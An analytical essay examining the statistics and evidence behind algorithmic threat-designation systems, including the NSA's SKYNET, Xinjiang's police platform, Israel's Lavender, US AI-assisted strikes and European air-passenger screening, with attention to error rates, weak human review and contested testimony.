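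For training and testing, the analysts had seven pairings of a phone number with a SIM card, all used by known couriers. A courier who swapped cards could account for more than one pairing. The analysts left out each pairing in turn, trained the program to tell the other six from 100,000 phones picked at random, and checked how highly the missing one scored. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier.

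The table gives the results at a threshold that catches half of the known couriers. The third column gives the number of phones that would be wrongly flagged if each false positive rate held across all 55 million.

| Method | False positive rate | Phones wrongly flagged | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 50% | 27,500,000 | 0.64 expected |
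| Distance from the average courier | 20% | 11,000,000 | not given |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest, with extra training data | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

A false positive rate of 0.008 per cent is very low, but couriers are rare. If 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the best version would flag 50 of them, along with about 4,400 other phones, so only 1.1 per cent of the flagged phones would be couriers'. There would have to be more than 8,800 couriers for most of the flagged phones to be theirs.

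### What seven phones can establish

Seven couriers are too few to settle any of these rates. The reported false positive rate is measured at the score that catches half of them, so it depends largely on the score of the middle-ranked courier. In the best version, about eight of the 100,000 random phones scored higher than that courier. With a count that small, sampling error alone means the true number of wrongly flagged phones could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. The share of couriers caught is even less certain, and could be as low as 10 per cent or as high as 90.

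The analysts also averaged the reciprocal of each missing courier's rank, so first place would count as 1 and tenth as 0.1. For the version trained on the seven couriers alone, the average was 1/9.9. The seven reciprocals therefore added up to about 0.7, so none of the couriers could have ranked first. The extra training data improved the false positive rate but lowered the average to 1/14. In their closing summary, the analysts quoted the improved false positive rate but gave the average as about 1/10, the better figure from before the extra data was added.

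The extra training data came from the NSA's own intelligence reports. The analysts searched these for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. But a number could appear in such a report because its owner was a courier or because a courier had once phoned him. Selecting numbers by their travel patterns also built the analysts' existing beliefs about how couriers move into the training data.

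The analysts were encouraged that the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the top 500 phones, when chance would have put fewer than one there. The program had clearly found a pattern, but the NSA monitors phones for many reasons, so the 21 didn't necessarily belong to couriers. The Intercept reported that the visible part of the list included alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, along with members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". It is also unclear whether the analysts removed the courier phones they had taken from the intelligence reports for training before scoring the 55 million. If they didn't, some of the 21 may have been those same phones.

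The choice of comparison group affected the results too. In early trials, the method based on the average courier had error rates of 10 to 20 per cent. It did much worse when the analysts used a comparison group of people whose phones had stayed in the region, who presumably had more in common with the couriers.

SKYNET also had human review. The companion slides published by The Intercept include a "human in the loop" who was to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports. The analyst would look for common routes and meeting places, check which other phones were there at the time, look for a companion on the journey, and then repeat these steps for the phones found. The last step was a comparison with other known and suspected phones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the same call records that produced the score, and only the final comparison seems likely to add information from elsewhere.

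### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide identifies the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The analysts thought it probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, who ran Al Jazeera's bureau in Islamabad. The slide shows his photograph, his number in a US database of terrorism suspects, and his employer, Al Jazeera. It labels him a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement.

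Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" was not a member of either. He had interviewed bin Laden several times, received his taped messages for broadcast and spent his career reporting on the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who interviewed bin Laden in 1997, called Zaidan first class and said that, by the NSA's standard, any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect.

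Zaidan, a journalist, already had a number in the database, so somebody had apparently listed him before SKYNET scored his phone. The program found that his phone moved like a courier's, which was probably true, since his work took him to the same cities as couriers to meet the same sort of people. The label of al-Qaeda member was a separate inference, which the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain.

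The analysts nevertheless presented Zaidan's score as a demonstration of what SKYNET could do. If analysts treat a person's existing label as evidence that the program works, and then treat the program's score as evidence for the label, they cannot find a mistake in either by comparing the two.

An intelligence agency might also want to follow a journalist's phone without believing that he is a militant. In a letter of May 2010, Bin Laden warned that journalists might be under surveillance without knowing it, "especially Ahmad Zaydan", and that someone could hide a tracking chip in their belongings before a meeting. Zaidan's high score could have been useful for this kind of surveillance, but it was very weak evidence of membership.

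Zaidan's later career has not settled the matter. In August 2025 he became media adviser to Ahmed al-Sharaa, Syria's transitional president. A Jordan Daily report implied that he had once been a figure in the Muslim Brotherhood. Even if that is true, it does not prove he was a member in 2012, and it has no bearing on the claim about al-Qaeda.

### Did SKYNET kill anyone?

The slides attracted more attention in February 2016, when the technology site Ars Technica reported that the programme might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) said more cautiously that thousands of Pakistanis may have been mislabelled. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reported that the data scientist Patrick Ball strongly criticised the NSA's use of machine learning. Martin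 Robbins replied in the Guardian by asking whether, and how, anyone had used SKYNET's output to choose targets.

The critics were right that a test on seven phones can't support a false positive rate of 0.008 per cent, and that even that rate would produce a list made up almost entirely of innocent people. But the slides don't show that the NSA drew up a list of 4,400 names. The analysts looked at the 100 and 500 highest scores, called their findings preliminary and wrote that much remained to be done.

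The claim that SKYNET caused thousands of deaths is much weaker. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted roughly 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by US drones in Pakistan over the whole campaign, most of them before 2012. SKYNET could have caused thousands of those deaths only if it had been behind most of the strikes, including many that predate the courier slides. Those who suspect a link often quote Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was describing a general practice and did not say that this program chose anyone.

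Just Security thought SKYNET's analysis was probably one of several sources available to analysts and commanders, rather than the only basis for selecting targets. If so, its errors would be less deadly but harder to trace, because nobody could say afterwards how much a score had contributed to a decision. Records show that US officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown", so even someone with full access to the files would struggle to work out how many had been targets.

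In March 2017 Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, sued the US government, alleging that it had put them on a kill list. The government argued that Zaidan could not rely on a leaked classified document, but the trial judge allowed him to cite it. In June 2018 the judge rejected Zaidan's claim because he had not adequately connected SKYNET's list to the alleged kill list. He had not named anyone on SKYNET's list whom the United States had attacked, and the judge saw no reason to assume that everyone on that list was also on the kill list. Zaidan did not appeal.

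Kareem based his case on five aerial attacks that he said had narrowly missed him in the summer of 2016, including one with a Hellfire missile fired from a drone. The trial judge at first let part of the case proceed, but dismissed it in 2019 after the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that would endanger national security. The appeals court ordered dismissal on a different ground. Judge Henderson (2021) wrote in *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Cheri Haspel* that Syria was full of armed forces that summer, and that Kareem had not plausibly shown either that the attacks were American or that they were aimed at him. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Reprieve, *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit*).

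To get into court, each man had to offer facts about a secret process, and the government holds nearly all of those facts. These rulings therefore do not establish that the men were absent from a list.

### The police app in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, a region of western China with 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, ordinary police officers used software with a similar purpose on their phones. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects data on residents and alerts officials to those it classes as suspicious. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, supplied it.

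Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines the mobile app through which officials used the platform. The organisation obtained a copy of the November 2017 version in early 2018, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. The investigators had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could read the forms, menus and instructions but not the files of real residents. They also did not see the central system that sent out the alerts.

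From what Human Rights Watch could see, much of the platform worked by simple written rules. For example, officers were supposed to investigate if the person driving a car was not its registered owner. Human Rights Watch could not tell how much the central system used more advanced analysis. It suspected that the platform as a whole was less sophisticated than officials claimed, so the best-documented case of mass threat designation may have needed very little machine learning.

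The app lists 36 types of people for special attention. Some have a plausible connection with violence, such as people who know how to make explosives. Others cover people who have gone on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", had more children than the law allows, or stopped using a smartphone. Another covers people who do not socialise with their neighbours and seldom use the front door. The app also treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, Viber and many of the virtual private networks (VPNs) people use to get round censorship.

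The platform also flagged people whose relatives had opened a new phone account, left the country or become impossible to contact. Such rules can flag many people quickly. If one resident in 100 opened a new phone account in a given month, and each had five close relatives, with no relative counted twice, the first rule alone would flag 5 per cent of the population.

### What the app told officers to do

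The platform sent officers its alerts as "investigative missions". For an alert about unusual electricity use, an officer received the dates and the meter reading, visited the resident and picked a reason from a menu. The options included new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, and "no explanation", which the app treated as suspicious. The officer then decided whether the police should investigate in depth.

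From July 2016, drivers in Xinjiang had to swipe an identity card before buying petrol. The platform compared the card with the car's registration and raised an alert if the two didn't match. An officer then had to find out whether the driver had borrowed, rented or bought the car. At some checkpoints, scanners called "data doors" secretly read the identifying numbers of people's phones as they walked through. If a person matched an entry in the system, the app's code allowed for three responses: collecting information, holding the person for interrogation, or arresting them immediately.

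Because a home visit can produce new evidence, this review is better in principle than the one in SKYNET's slides, but the officer had good reasons not to clear anyone. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and in the wider security campaign the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal. An officer might therefore come under suspicion for wrongly clearing a resident, but would probably face no consequences for wrongly reporting one.

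Former residents described the results to Human Rights Watch, which changed their names. Officials phoned the mother of Aylin, a student abroad, and asked how long she had had her number. When she said 11 years, they told her she was lying and that it was seven. She was frightened and accidentally hung up, and later got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained her and her son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin. A mismatch between a phone and its owner is one of the app's 36 types, so using her son's identity card gave the police grounds for another inquiry.

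Alim had spent several weeks in a detention centre for "disturbing social order". He moved freely for a week after his release, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall and the police took him to their station. He protested that they had released him because he was innocent. An officer explained that "they update the list every day" and advised him to stay away from public places.

### China's justification

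The Chinese government presents the surveillance as a defence against terrorism, separatism and extremism. Xinjiang has had serious attacks, including the bombing of a market in its capital, Urumqi, in 2014. In a March 2019 policy paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014. Officials claim their systems target terrorists "with precision".

Human Rights Watch replies that many or most of the behaviours in the app have no clear relationship to terrorism, and that Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that the definitions can cover an "abnormal" beard. The app's instructions to officers do include looking for violent recordings and for the families of suicide bombers, but judging by its menus, these searches are a small part of their work.

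The government's own figure of 13,000 people arrested also fits badly with the claim of precision. Credible estimates put the number of people in Xinjiang's "political education" camps at up to a million. Even if everyone arrested had been in the camps, they would have made up little more than 1 per cent of a million inmates. The authorities could answer that the camps are for people whom extremism might influence, not for terrorists, but a category defined by what people might come to believe has no ground truth against which to check an official's label.

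### From flags to detentions

The app shows the platform's rules but not how many people it flagged. In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, a set of classified documents from Xinjiang that includes some figures. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious in the week of 19 to 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed 706 in criminal detention. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents fabricated.

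By these figures, 67 per cent of the people flagged lost their liberty. That percentage measures how often officials acted on a flag, not how often the platform's flags were correct. The remaining third were not necessarily people whom reviewers had cleared, since the police may have failed to find some of them. Officials detained more than 16,000 people in about a week, which left little time for careful inquiry into each. At that rate, they would have detained some 850,000 people in a year in southern Xinjiang alone, close to outside estimates for the camps, though a single week is a weak basis for projection.

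In December 2020 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of another leak, a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in the same part of the region. The list appears to date from late 2018 and gives the reasons for detaining people whom the platform had flagged. About a tenth of the entries mention terrorism or extremism. Most of the rest concern lawful conduct, such as studying the Quran, wearing religious dress, travelling or repeatedly switching off a phone.

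One entry is for a woman the researchers called Ms. T. The platform had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. The list gives the length of each call to the second. The researchers called the number and reached her sister.

The Aksu list is better evidence of real outcomes than the app or the SKYNET slides because it links named people to a reason and a result. But everyone on it was already in detention, so it does not show how many other residents had a sister abroad, were flagged, and faced nothing worse than a visit from an officer.

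## Testimony from wars: Lavender in Gaza and AI-assisted strikes elsewhere

Most of the evidence about Lavender comes from people who say they used it. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, quoted six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting tools during the war in Gaza. In September 2026, Yuval Abraham and his co-director Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary based on interviews with 24 soldiers. The Israeli military disputes much of this testimony. Neither side has published the software, its scores or its list, so any description of Lavender has to be pieced together from the witnesses' accounts, Israeli commanders' prewar statements and the army's replies.

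### A list of junior fighters

Before October 2023, the army used the term "human target" for a senior militant whom it was prepared to kill at home, even with civilians around. An officer proposing a target had to cross-check the evidence of the militant's rank, find his address and phone, and establish when he was home. There were only a few dozen targets. After Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, according to Abraham's sources. A senior officer identified as B. said the army didn't know who the junior members were because it hadn't routinely tracked them.

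Lavender's task was to find those people, while a companion system called the Gospel proposed buildings and other sites. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that the targeting division using the Gospel had gone from producing 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day in the war of May 2021. A lecturer interviewed by the US broadcaster NPR gave a much lower figure, about 200 targets in 10 to 12 days. The Gospel could also recommend the private homes of suspected militants, so its list of sites was partly a list of people too.

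After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the Gospel had data on targets but lacked examples of what was not a target, because the army had discarded the candidates that analysts rejected. Outsiders do not know whether Lavender's developers kept rejected candidates.

### From phone records to a score

Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers supplied data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and the program learned which traits those members shared. It then rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. This sounds like positive-unlabelled learning, though none of the witnesses describes the algorithm.

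They do not list the traits either. The proxies that Wolf cites, such as changing phones every few months or sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant, come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a book that the commander of Unit 8200 published under a pen name in 2021. The book explains how an army could build a "target machine" from hundreds or thousands of such traits, but it does not name Lavender. The machine it describes closely resembles Lavender, but this does not establish that Lavender used those proxies.

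A 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University is better evidence about a working system. "Colonel Yoav", who commanded Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to people on lists of known militants. He said the army first used it in May 2021, when it identified commanders of Hamas missile squads. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, and he added that people made the final decisions. Abraham obtained the slides, which show the same steps.

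The choice of training cases could have caused Lavender to misidentify people. A source who worked with the data science team said that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry in the training data. A program trained on the phone records of rescue workers will look for other people who phone and travel as they do. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that there was no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

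According to the officers, Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. B. said most of its mistakes were of this last kind, such as when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. The phone Adem lent to his brother-in-law caused the same kind of mistake in the earlier example. War makes such mistakes more common, since people lose their phones or lend them to relatives.

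The army had no fixed rating above which it treated a person as a target. On days when it ran short of targets, B. said, it attacked people with lower ratings, because commanders kept demanding more names. At its peak, the list held about 37,000 people, or 1.6 per cent of Gaza's population. When the army broadened its definition of a Hamas operative, B. said, the list grew to include police officers and civil defence staff, "on whom it would be a shame to waste bombs".

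### What the 10 per cent can mean

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged 90 per cent of the selections correct, and the army then allowed officers to adopt the lists wholesale.

Everyone in the sample was already on the list, so the 90 per cent figure measures precision. The other 10 per cent cannot be the false positive rate, because a system that flagged one in ten of Gaza's non-militants would have produced more than 200,000 names. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly flagged, the false positive rate was below 0.2 per cent. That would be impressive for a screening program, but 3,700 people would still have been wrongly marked for death.

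If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone means that the true number of wrong names on a list of that length could range from about 2,500 to 5,000. The definition of a correct identification probably matters more. Abraham first writes that the sample tested "affiliation with Hamas" and later that 10 per cent of the targets did not belong to its military wing. Those are different tests, because Hamas also ran Gaza's ministries and police. If the staff approved 270 of 300 names, but one in ten of those 270 was a policeman or a civil servant, only 243 would be fighters and the error rate would be 19 per cent.

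The officers do not explain how the staff established the truth about each person, or whether they used anything beyond the records that had produced the scores.

The figure also applies only to the threshold in force when the staff drew the sample. Suppose the list then had 20,000 names, 90 per cent of them correct, and a lower threshold added another 17,000, 60 per cent of them correct. The longer list would contain 8,800 wrong names, or 24 per cent of the total. These numbers are invented, but a lower threshold would almost certainly have raised the share of errors.

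The film *NAZA* gives a higher figure, 15 per cent, but two articles describe it differently. According to the International Cinephile Society's *Venice 2026 review* (2026), an officer in the film admits that Lavender is wrong about 15 per cent of the time. Screen Daily describes 15 per cent as the error rate that the army considered acceptable. Neither article explains how anyone arrived at the number. On a list of 37,000, the difference between 10 and 15 per cent is 1,850 people.

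### Twenty seconds for each name

The officers said that after the sample check, they no longer had to examine the intelligence behind a name or ask why the machine had chosen it. For suspected junior members, the one remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. An officer could check the target's sex by listening to a voice on the phone. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and had "zero added value".

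This review was nominal and would not reliably have detected even that a target was a child. One source said that Lavender marked some minors because being over 17 was usual for a militant but not required for being on the list.

At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review all 37,000 in 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would have taken 100 officers about a month, working 12 hours a day. That is a substantial burden in wartime, but hardly impossible for an army preparing to bomb these people's homes. Time was short partly because of how many people the army chose to attack and how soon.

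Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One argued that in a war a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, and that the army had to accept the margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

Some evidence supports B.'s distrust of soldiers' judgement. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a battalion in Rafah that killed around 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists. An officer in the battalion testified that all but two had been unarmed. The case is not directly comparable with Lavender, because an unarmed person may still belong to an armed group and the soldiers applied their label after the killing. Lavender would be more fairly compared with the army's older procedure, in which analysts cross-checked the evidence on each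 man. Nobody has published an error rate for that procedure, so B.'s claim that the machine had "proven itself" rests on the sample check alone.

### "Where's Daddy?" and the bombing of homes

To attack someone on the list, the army also had to find him. The officers said it had linked people to their family homes and used several automatic programs to watch for their return. One of these was called "Where's Daddy?". An officer entered hundreds of names into it, and when a tracked person came home, the program alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing.

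In the first two weeks, the officers entered the names of several thousand people, including members of Hamas's elite force, its anti-tank crews and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. Later, one source said, they added everyone Lavender had marked. Another source recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative one day because attacks had slowed. He said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision to make at his level.

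Tracking can go wrong even when the label is right. The directors of *NAZA* told Screen Daily that the army sometimes bombed the wrong house, or destroyed a home when the man it wanted was not there. A phone given to a brother could make him look like a militant and then lead the bombers to his family.

Attacking targets at home endangered many people whom Lavender had never rated highly. Two of the six officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target, and three said it used only unguided bombs on such targets, to save the expensive ones. B. said the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again. The film's title, Naza, is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, which soldiers used as a unit of measurement. A witness quoted in The National (2026) said that "twenty Naza became a benchmark".

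United Nations figures fit this account. In the first month of the war, 6,120 of the dead, more than half the total, came from 1,340 families. The figures do not show which of these people died because a program had flagged a relative.

### The Israeli military's account

The military replied to the Lavender investigation in April 2024 and to the film on 1 October 2026. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) sets out the second reply in seven points, some of which directly concern AI. The table compares the main claims.

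| Question | Officers' account | Israeli military's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is Lavender? | A program that rates each person's likelihood of being a militant | A database that helps analysts, not a list of targets approved for attack |
| Who identifies a target? | Lavender does, and an officer confirms that the person is male | Authorised intelligence officers only, after an analyst's independent examination |
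| How many civilians may a strike endanger? | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior member, and more than 100 for some commanders | No fixed number; officers assess each strike individually |
| Who decides on the strike? | Officers give permission quickly if the expected civilian deaths are within the limit | Operational commanders, after professional planners have prepared it |

In 2024 the military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. That is hard to reconcile with the colonel's lecture, in which he described a system for doing this. The NZ Herald also reported that Lavender uses a percentage score to predict how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. In its 2026 reply, the military called Lavender a database that assists analysts. That could well be true, since a database can hold a score for each person, but the reply omitted the disputed part of the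 system, which is the prediction of who is a militant.

The statement that AI has "never independently selected targets" contradicts the officers less directly than it seems to, because they also say a person approved every name. The two accounts differ on what happened before approval. The military says an analyst independently verified that each target was lawful, while the officers say they were told this was unnecessary. The NZ Herald reports that an analyst vets recommendations and a senior officer adds those that pass to a target bank, but it is unclear whether this procedure applied to Lavender's names.

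Several of the military's points concern what its "binding directives" permit. Soldiers do not always follow such directives, but the six officers said their superiors had approved both the reliance on Lavender and the limits on civilian deaths. One of the two accounts must therefore be wrong about what the policy was.

The military's best argument is that intelligence officers see only the early stages of a strike. In *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*, Shapiro (2026) reports the military's complaint that the film leaves out the planners who work to reduce civilian harm, the legal advisers who review strikes and the commanders who approve or reject them. An intelligence officer might well not know that a commander had cancelled an attack. This weakens the testimony about how many civilians the army was ultimately willing to kill, including one witness's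 claim that commanders approved a strike they expected to kill about 500. The military says it never approved a strike with an expected civilian toll close to that.

The argument is weaker against the testimony about designation, because deciding whether a man belongs to Hamas is intelligence work, and these witnesses did that work. A legal adviser or planner could in principle reopen the question, but would probably take the man's membership as given and concentrate on the bomb, the building and the people inside it.

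### How far to trust the witnesses

The six people in the article may be among the 24 in the film, so they can't be counted together as 30 independent witnesses. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that they had published some of the film's testimony almost immediately in earlier investigations. Abraham took part in both projects, and he said in *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a +972 Magazine podcast interview, that he finds most of his sources by asking one contact to introduce him to the next. People who know one another may have served in the same few units, and their experience may not be typical of the army.

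The sources' varied motives make their accounts more credible. Some felt guilt or shame, while others were proud of their work and saw nothing wrong with it, so they had little reason to make the army look bad. Several sources also incriminated themselves, although this was less risky because the journalists had hidden their identities.

Abraham said that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three sources for a claim, and often four or five. The number of sources cited in print varies by claim. Four sources gave the figure of 37,000 names, three described the use of unguided bombs, and two gave the limits of 15 or 20 civilians. The 20 seconds and the 1,200 added names each come from one person describing his own work. Each account is good evidence of how that person worked, but others may have worked differently.

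The witnesses also disagree about timing. One officer, E., said the army bombed junior members' homes on a mass scale only in the first week or two of the war, then stopped, mainly to save munitions. But the sources said the army approved relying on Lavender about two weeks into the war, and one said officers added all its names to the tracking programs a few weeks later, when ground forces entered Gaza. Another source, A., said the high limits on civilian deaths lasted for most of his service. If E. is right, the mass bombing was nearly over by the time Lavender's list was formally approved, and the program caused fewer deaths than the article implies. People in different units could honestly remember different things, but the disagreement makes it impossible to say how many strikes began with Lavender.

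The other press reports add less support than one would expect from their number. Fortune (2024) repeated the main claims, noted that none of the sources was named and said it could not verify their accounts. The London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* quotes B.'s remark about trusting a statistical mechanism, though its author also did her own interviews. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* has more tangible evidence. In May 2024 the organisation found what appeared to be operational data from the military's digital tools, which the army had apparently posted online by mistake. Such data can help confirm what the tools do, but not how long an officer spent reviewing a name.

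Critics have also attacked the film's fairness. The military says the directors did not put their allegations to it before release. *The Real “NAZA”* (O'Donoghue, 2026), written for HonestReporting, a group that campaigns against what it sees as anti-Israel bias in the media, accuses the directors of selectively editing remarks by Israel's president, Isaac Herzog, and of making explosive claims without substantiation. The editing complaint is relevant to how careful the directors were, but not to what officers say about Lavender. The directors also have a firm view of the war, which they call a genocide, and Abraham chooses a few remarks from conversations that can last six hours.

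The military is not neutral either, since it is accused of the killings and controls the records. The colonel gave his lecture before the war and for his own purposes, so it is independent of this dispute, and it makes the officers' description of a score and a threshold very likely to be right. Their account of cursory review is also credible, at least for some units early in the war. The 10 per cent figure is much less reliable, because it is a second-hand summary of a test whose method nobody has described.

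### The army's own count of dead fighters

The Israeli military also kept a database of militants it believed it had killed. +972 Magazine, working with Local Call and the Guardian, obtained its May 2025 figures. Military intelligence listed 47,653 people as active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, a total of 8,900.

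Gaza's Health Ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. The 8,900 militants in the leaked figures made up 17 per cent of that total, so the journalists inferred that 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. If they counted only the militants whose deaths were certain, the civilian share rose to 86 per cent. The Gaza authorities' count had passed 73,000 by September 2026, according to Internazionale's *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (2026), but the leaked figures for militants stop in May 2025.

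The calculation treats everyone not on the list of dead militants as a civilian. Intelligence sources told the journalists that the list omits fighters whose bodies nobody could identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. If the 53,000 dead included 4,000 such people, the civilian share would be 76 per cent. But the Health Ministry may have missed many deaths. If the real total were 80,000 and the number of militants still 8,900, the civilian share would be 89 per cent. The evidence is therefore too uncertain to support the headline's "at least 83%", though even 76 per cent is far above the 50 per cent implied by the one-to-one ratio that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed in 2024.

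The military at first did not dispute the database's figures. Three weeks later it asked to rephrase its reply and called them incorrect, but gave no others. Its own public total of militants killed had earlier dropped from 17,000 in August 2024 to 14,000 two months later. A security source said the older totals relied largely on commanders' estimates, while the database linked each name to a specific piece of intelligence. This makes the database the better source, but journalists saw only its totals and could not check individual cases.

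The 83 per cent figure covers everyone killed in the war by any means, so it does not measure Lavender's error rate. It includes people shot by ground troops and people killed in strikes on buildings proposed by the Gospel or a human analyst. Above all, it includes bystanders. The officer A. gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. If a bomb kills them all, 91 per cent of the dead are civilians even though the label was correct.

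A simple model makes it possible to separate the two effects. Suppose that each strike kills the person on the list and c bystanders, all of them civilians, and that a share e of the people on the list are not militants. Then:

civilian share of the dead = (c + e) / (c + 1)

With ten bystanders killed per strike, raising the error rate from zero to 10 per cent increases the civilian share of deaths only from 90.9 to 91.8 per cent. A civilian share of 83 per cent would result if every label was correct and each strike killed an average of 4.9 bystanders, but also if half the labels were wrong and each strike killed an average of 1.9. Which of these happened cannot be determined from the total number of dead. Measuring Lavender's errors would require finding out who the people on its list were.

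Even if all 8,900 dead militants in the database had been on Lavender's list, they would make up less than a quarter of its 37,000 names, which are sometimes mistaken for a count of people killed. Some of the others on the list may have been civilians who were wrongly labelled and killed, but nobody has published how many.

### American strikes in Iraq and Iran

US forces have also used AI to find targets, but officials have mostly described systems that detect objects. On 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg later that month that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets. Moore was talking about computer vision, which recognises things such as rocket launchers in images, and said people checked its suggestions.

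One of the American strikes in Iraq killed a student named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Outsiders do not know whether an algorithm selected the place where he died. An algorithm could have selected it without labelling him a militant, since he could have been near a real weapons store or an ordinary building that the software had mistaken for one. His death would be a case of threat designation only if someone had targeted al-Rawi himself because of an inference from data, and there is no public evidence of that.

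The American campaign against Iran in 2026 was much larger. The usual figures are about 1,000 targets a day and 13,000 targets in 38 days, but the second averages only 342 a day. The first is presumably the pace at the start of the campaign or the most that planners could handle.

Neither figure separates people from sites. A missile launcher, a radar station and a general at home could each count as one target, so these totals don't show how many individuals the US military designated, with or without AI. The pace of attack is also a poor guide to how long planners spent on each target. They could have selected an airbase years earlier and rechecked it many times, but they might have only minutes to decide about a man who had just switched on a phone. A count of civilian deaths in Iran would not give the software's error rate either, because it would include both bystanders and people targeted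 by mistake, as the Gaza figure does.

Mistakes about people are harder to catch than mistakes about sites. A recent photograph might have shown that the school in Minab was no longer a military site, but you can't tell whether a man belongs to an armed group from a photograph of him entering his house.

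## Official counts and audits of passenger screening, watchlists and police lists

European governments publish how many air passengers their software flags and how many of those flags human checkers reject, so anyone can calculate the rejection rate. Armies rarely publish either number for their own software.

Airlines have to send governments the passenger name record of each booking, which can include the route, contact details and payment method. A program compares these records with police databases and with sets of conditions, called patterns, that investigators associate with crimes such as smuggling or terrorism. Staff check the resulting alerts by hand and pass the ones they consider sound to border guards or other police.

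### Alerts that checkers discard

In 2019 the software flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers for a closer look, and staff forwarded 0.11 per cent of all passengers' cases. The EDPB, the board of the EU's data protection authorities, quoted these European Commission statistics in a letter about the system. Of every million passengers, the software flagged 5,900, and staff dismissed about 4,800 of those flags, or 81 per cent.

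According to a summary by the legal journal eucrim, the European Commission's *On the review of Directive 2016/681* (2020) took the small fraction passed on as a sign that the system was finding high-risk passengers without troubling honest ones. But a program that chose passengers at random could produce an equally small fraction, so the figure measures only how much work the system creates for the police, not whether it picks the right people. The EDPB also thought the review had few case studies for a system that processes so much data.

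Germany's figures, which the federal government supplies in answers to parliamentary questions from the Left party, are newer and more detailed. The Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) reports that in 2024 the software opened 214,240 cases among about 154 million passengers, and that staff at the Federal Criminal Police Office forwarded 89,982 of these cases. For 2025, the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) reports 247,042 cases among 177 million passengers, and 100,406 forwarded cases. Staff discarded the rest, which made up 58 per cent of cases in 2024 and 59 per cent in 2025.

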